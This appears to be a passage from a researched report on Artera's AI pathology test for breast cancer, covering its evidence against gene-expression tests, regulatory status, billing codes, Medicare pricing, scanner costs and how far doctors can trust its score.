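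The mix of patients matters just as much. Ranking patients is easy in a group that includes both tiny tumours with clear nodes and large tumours with several affected nodes, and harder when everyone has similar disease. Ataraxis's test had a C-index of about 0.71 in its outside groups, but 0.67 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.74) in the patients used for a direct comparison with the 21-gene test, which had 0.61 (0.49 to 0.73). The intervals overlap, so even with the same patients it is unclear which test was better.

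The tests also differ in the event they predict. Artera and Caris predict distant spread, while Ataraxis and TumorSight use broader measures of recurrence. The event also differed between Artera's own results in B-20 and S8814.

Comparisons within TAILORx avoid most of these problems but have one of their own, because treatment depended on the Recurrence Score. Patients with scores of 26 or more were assigned to chemotherapy. If chemotherapy prevented some of their recurrences, high scores look less dangerous than they would have without it, and the Recurrence Score seems less accurate than it is. An AI model trained on the same outcomes can learn the risks that remained after treatment, which gives it an advantage over a gene test designed years earlier. The fairest comparison within TAILORx uses patients with scores of 11 to 25, whose treatment was randomized, but it leaves out the patients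 whom the Recurrence Score separates best.

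## Who can get the test, and what does its use depend on?

In the United States, doctors can get a result from Artera's breast model in two ways. A hospital's own pathology laboratory can run the FDA-cleared software, or the doctor can order a separate test, which the FDA has not cleared, from Artera's laboratory in Florida. Artera also has permission to sell a version in Europe. But as of early December 2026, no major treatment guideline appears to recommend any of these versions, and the US billing code that fits the cleared software does not take effect until January 2027.

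### Three products with similar names

| | ArteraAI Breast | ArteraAI Breast Cancer Test | ArteraAI Breast Cancer Assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Pathology laboratories with a validated scanner | Artera's laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida | Pathology laboratories in Europe |
| Legal basis | FDA clearance | Laboratory-developed test | CE mark (EU) and UKCA mark (UK) |
| Where doctors can order it | United States | 49 US states, not New York | Depends on local partners |
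| Advertised turnaround | Same day | 1–2 days after the specimen arrives | Not stated |
| Advertised as predicting chemotherapy benefit | No | Yes, for some patients | Only in general terms |

The names are easy to confuse. CancerNetwork's (2026) report on the clearance gave a turnaround of one to two days, which is Artera's figure for the Florida test, while Clinical Lab Products reports same-day results for the cleared software.

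A doctor can order the Florida test by faxing a form to Artera, which faxes back the report after it receives the specimen and runs the model. Artera offers the Florida test only for women, so a man with breast cancer would need the cleared software. Some doctors can join an early-access programme, in which they give feedback on the report and their patients pay nothing. This suggests that the Florida test is still at an early commercial stage.

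Artera's laboratory doesn't offer the breast test in New York because the state has its own permit system for laboratories. Artera's prostate test was also unavailable there until the company obtained a permit, so the breast test may become available there too. The exclusion doesn't apply to the FDA-cleared software.

Artera (2026) announced the test's CE mark on 21 April. The mark allows sales in the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which have about 450 million people, but health systems there don't have to pay for it. At the time, Artera was still talking to laboratories about how doctors would order the test. In June, Corey Speers, who presented the S8814 results, said in VJOncology's *Expanding the clinical use of multimodal AI in breast cancer care* (2026) that the test was "available in Europe". It could legally be sold there, but patients in some countries may have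 had no way to get it. In the UK, an Artera partner offers a version of the test.

### Why seek clearance at all?

Artera didn't need the FDA's permission to sell a breast test from its own laboratory. For decades, the FDA claimed authority over such laboratory-developed tests but mostly chose not to use it. The laboratories still need certification under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 federal law. CLIA inspectors check things such as staff, equipment and the reliability of measurements, but they don't require a laboratory to prove that its test predicts what happens to patients.

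In April 2024, the FDA finalised a rule that would have gradually required laboratory-developed tests to meet the same requirements as other devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that a test performed by a laboratory is a service, not a device, and the FDA withdrew it that September. So the version of Artera's test that makes the strongest claim, that it predicts chemotherapy benefit, has had no FDA review.

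Artera may have sought authorisation for its prostate software in November 2024 partly because it feared the 2024 rule. That can't have been why it sought authorisation for the breast test, because it filed that application nine months after the court's decision.

A more likely reason is that a laboratory-developed test can only be run in the laboratory that developed it. If Artera wants hospitals to run the software themselves, it has to sell the software as a device, which requires clearance. A largely AI-written blog post, *(Superceded, Too Long) Artera AI Prostate Test (Documents, Links)* (2026), gives the same explanation for the company's two prostate products. It adds that FDA authorisation protects the business if the law on laboratory tests changes.

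The law might change. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026) lists a CLIA bill covering digital pathology that was introduced in the House of Representatives in June. In July, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programme Medicare, asked for views on reforming CLIA and singled out digital pathology and AI.

### Billing codes and prices

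Artera doesn't advertise a price for either US version. It tells patients that the cost of the Florida test depends on their insurance, and it has a financial assistance programme.

To bill an insurer in the normal way, a laboratory needs a code for the service. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, issued about half a dozen for slide-analysis tests a few years ago and then seemingly stopped, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Big News for Digital Pathology* (2026). It started again in February 2026 with Category III codes, which are temporary and meant for new technology.

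One of them, 1106T, closely matches ArteraAI Breast. Discoveries in Health Policy's *AMA Releases Cat III Codes* (2026) reproduces the code's wording, which describes software that analyses H&E slides of breast cancer and reports the risks of distant metastasis at five and ten years. The code takes effect in January 2027. Artera doesn't own it, so any company whose test fits the description can use it. Caris MI Clarity might not qualify, because its second risk estimate covers years five to fifteen.

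The code also includes scanning the slides. If a laboratory makes a new slide just for the software, it can't bill for that separately.

A billing code lets a laboratory submit a bill, but insurers decide whether to pay and how much. For 2027, CMS proposed hospital outpatient prices of $350.50 for each of two bladder cancer tests that analyse slides, $750.50 for a pancreatic cancer test and about $750 for Artera's prostate test. Medicare has paid about $3,900 for Oncotype DX in recent years. If the breast test is priced in the same range as the other slide tests, it will cost Medicare at most a fifth as much as Oncotype DX.

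Those prices were part of a plan that laboratories strongly opposed, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). CMS proposed to take ten existing codes for software analysis off Medicare's fee schedule for laboratory tests, arguing that analysing data a laboratory has already produced is not a laboratory test. CMS would set the price for hospital outpatients. Elsewhere, the regional contractors that process Medicare claims would each set their own, so payment could vary by region.

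CMS issued the final outpatient rule on 3 November. Muoio (2026), in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, describes its main contested policies as "moderated, but largely intact". This judgement covers the whole rule, most of which does not concern pathology, so it doesn't show how much a laboratory will be paid for running the breast software.

Artera does not appear to have announced that Medicare or any private insurer covers the breast test. *Major News* (2026), another mostly AI-written post from Discoveries in Health Policy, predicts that insurers will ask what the score adds to age, tumour size and nodal status, and what it adds to a gene-expression test. The FDA did not require an answer to either question, so clearance alone may not persuade an insurer to pay.

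### What happened with the prostate test

Artera's prostate test already has a guideline recommendation and Medicare payment, which the breast test lacks. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres whose guidelines many insurers follow, recommends the prostate test for men with localised prostate cancer. *From Pixels to Prescriptions* (2026), on the blog Awesome Capital, says that the recommendation is in category 2A, meaning that the NCCN's experts agreed on it although the evidence was not of the highest level, and that Medicare payment began in January 2024. The blog isn't a strong source, and it wrongly describes the FDA-authorised prostate software as predictive, but Artera also says that patients with Medicare Part B should pay nothing for the laboratory version.

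| Step | Prostate | Breast, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of the prognostic model in a journal | 2022 | Conference abstracts only |
| Evidence of treatment prediction in a journal | 2023 | Conference abstracts only |
| Medicare payment | From January 2024 | Temporary code from January 2027, no coverage announced |
| NCCN recommendation | By 2024 | None announced |
| FDA authorisation or clearance | July 2025 | May 2026 |
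| Registry to study usefulness in practice | First patient in August 2026 | None announced |

The prostate test entered the guidelines and gained Medicare payment as a laboratory-developed test, before any FDA authorisation. The evidence for it consisted of journal articles and a clear result on treatment. Artera's *For Clinicians* summarises that result, which came from a trial that randomly assigned men having radiotherapy to a short course of hormone therapy or none. In men whom the model identified as likely to benefit, hormone therapy cut the rate of distant metastasis by about two thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.63). In the other men, it made little difference (0.92, 0.59 to 1.43). The p-value for the difference in effect between the two groups (the interaction) was 0.002.

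Neither B-20 nor S8814 has given the breast model a result as clear as this.

The breast test also has stronger competition. Artera says its prostate test is the only one the NCCN recommends for predicting who benefits from short-term hormone therapy, so the NCCN had no established alternative to consider. It would have to compare the breast test with gene-expression tests that large randomised trials have already used to guide treatment. The prostate test entered the guidelines about a year after a journal article on it was published. The breast test will probably take longer, unless Artera publishes much more convincing evidence than it has so far.

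The NCCN, the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the European Society for Medical Oncology have probably not recommended the breast test. Artera prominently advertises the recommendation of its prostate test and would likely have announced one for the breast test too. In June, Speers still hoped that publishing the S8814 results would bring the test into routine practice.

Even for prostate cancer, researchers have only just begun to study systematically whether the test improves decisions. Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026) reports that the first patient joined a nationwide registry for this purpose in August, more than two years after Medicare began paying for the test. Guideline writers and insurers evidently did not require such evidence first.

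### How much are speed and spare tissue worth?

Speers says that existing tests take 7 to 14 days and that women often don't want to wait that long. Same-day software would be faster, but it can't run until the pathologist has finished the usual work on the specimen.

Chemotherapy usually starts several weeks after surgery, once the patient has recovered, so a two-week gene test seldom delays it. For most patients, a faster result would mean less time spent worrying and perhaps one fewer appointment, which is worth having but wouldn't justify a less reliable answer. Speed matters more when a specimen has to be sent abroad or the laboratory must repeat a failed gene test.

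The test also spares tissue, because it works from a scan of the slide, whereas a gene test uses up part of the specimen. Surgery usually provides plenty of tumour tissue, so this matters mainly for very small cancers. Artera says there is no risk of an inconclusive result from too little tissue, but the software can fail for other reasons, as it did for some patients in the development trials.

### The cost of going digital

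The low price does not include the equipment for scanning slides. Most laboratories still diagnose mainly by looking at glass slides under a microscope, and a scanner that can handle a hospital's workload typically costs six figures.

If a laboratory pays $200,000 for a scanner that lasts five years and uses it only for this test, the scanner adds $200 to the cost of each result when there are 200 eligible patients a year. That is between a quarter and a little over half of what Medicare proposed to pay for comparable tests. With 40 patients a year, the scanner adds $1,000 per result, which is more than Medicare's entire proposed payment. These figures exclude image storage, maintenance and Artera's fee.

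Staff time adds to the cost, although the FDA notes that staff can do other work in the portal during the upload.

A laboratory that already scans all its slides has few of these costs. One example is CorePlus, which adopted Artera's prostate test in July. Imaging Technology News' *CorePlus Integrates Prostate Cancer Risk Stratification Tool into Digital Pathology Diagnostic Workflow* (2026) describes it as Puerto Rico's fully digital pathology laboratory. Artera does not appear to have named a laboratory that routinely runs the cleared breast software.

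This weakens the argument that the software will help patients whose hospitals can't get gene-expression tests. A hospital that can't afford gene tests is unlikely to own one of the two validated scanners. It could send specimens to Artera's laboratory instead, but the patient would have to wait for the specimen to be shipped, as she would with Oncotype DX, and the FDA has not cleared the test run there.

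Regional hospitals could share a scanner and split its cost. The software would also look much cheaper if laboratories bought scanners for other reasons, such as letting pathologists work remotely or get second opinions.

### Trusting a score nobody can check

The pathologist who releases the report can confirm that the slide shows cancer and that the tumour size is correct, but can't check the score. If a woman with a 3 cm, grade 3 tumour gets a low-risk result, her doctor can't tell whether the software found something reassuring in the tissue or made a mistake.

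Gene-expression tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Oncologists know which 21 genes Oncotype DX measures, but few could explain why a particular patient scored 14 rather than 24. They trust it mainly because thousands of women with low scores skipped chemotherapy in trials and did well. Showing which areas of the image influenced Artera's score might reassure some doctors, but similar trial results would be a far better reason to rely on the test.

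Most of the doctors who have praised the breast test in public, including Harbeck, Lin and Speers, have worked on the model or on studies of it. Eric Winer, an oncologist who directs the Yale Cancer Center, may be an exception. In Artera's announcement of the clearance, he calls it "an important advance on the road to personalizing treatments". Artera chose to include the quotation and didn't state in the announcement whether he has ties to the company.

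The consultancy Frost & Sullivan (2026) has given Artera an award for the breast test. Imaging Technology News' *Artera's Breast Cancer Stratification Tool Recognized for Innovation* (2026) reports that the consultancy cited scientific rigour, regulatory progress and a good fit with laboratories' existing work. This is a business award and is weak evidence of what oncologists think of the test.

Pathologists would have to sign the test's reports, but their opinions of it are harder to find than any other group's. Artera's announcement quotes only Winer and the company's chief executive.
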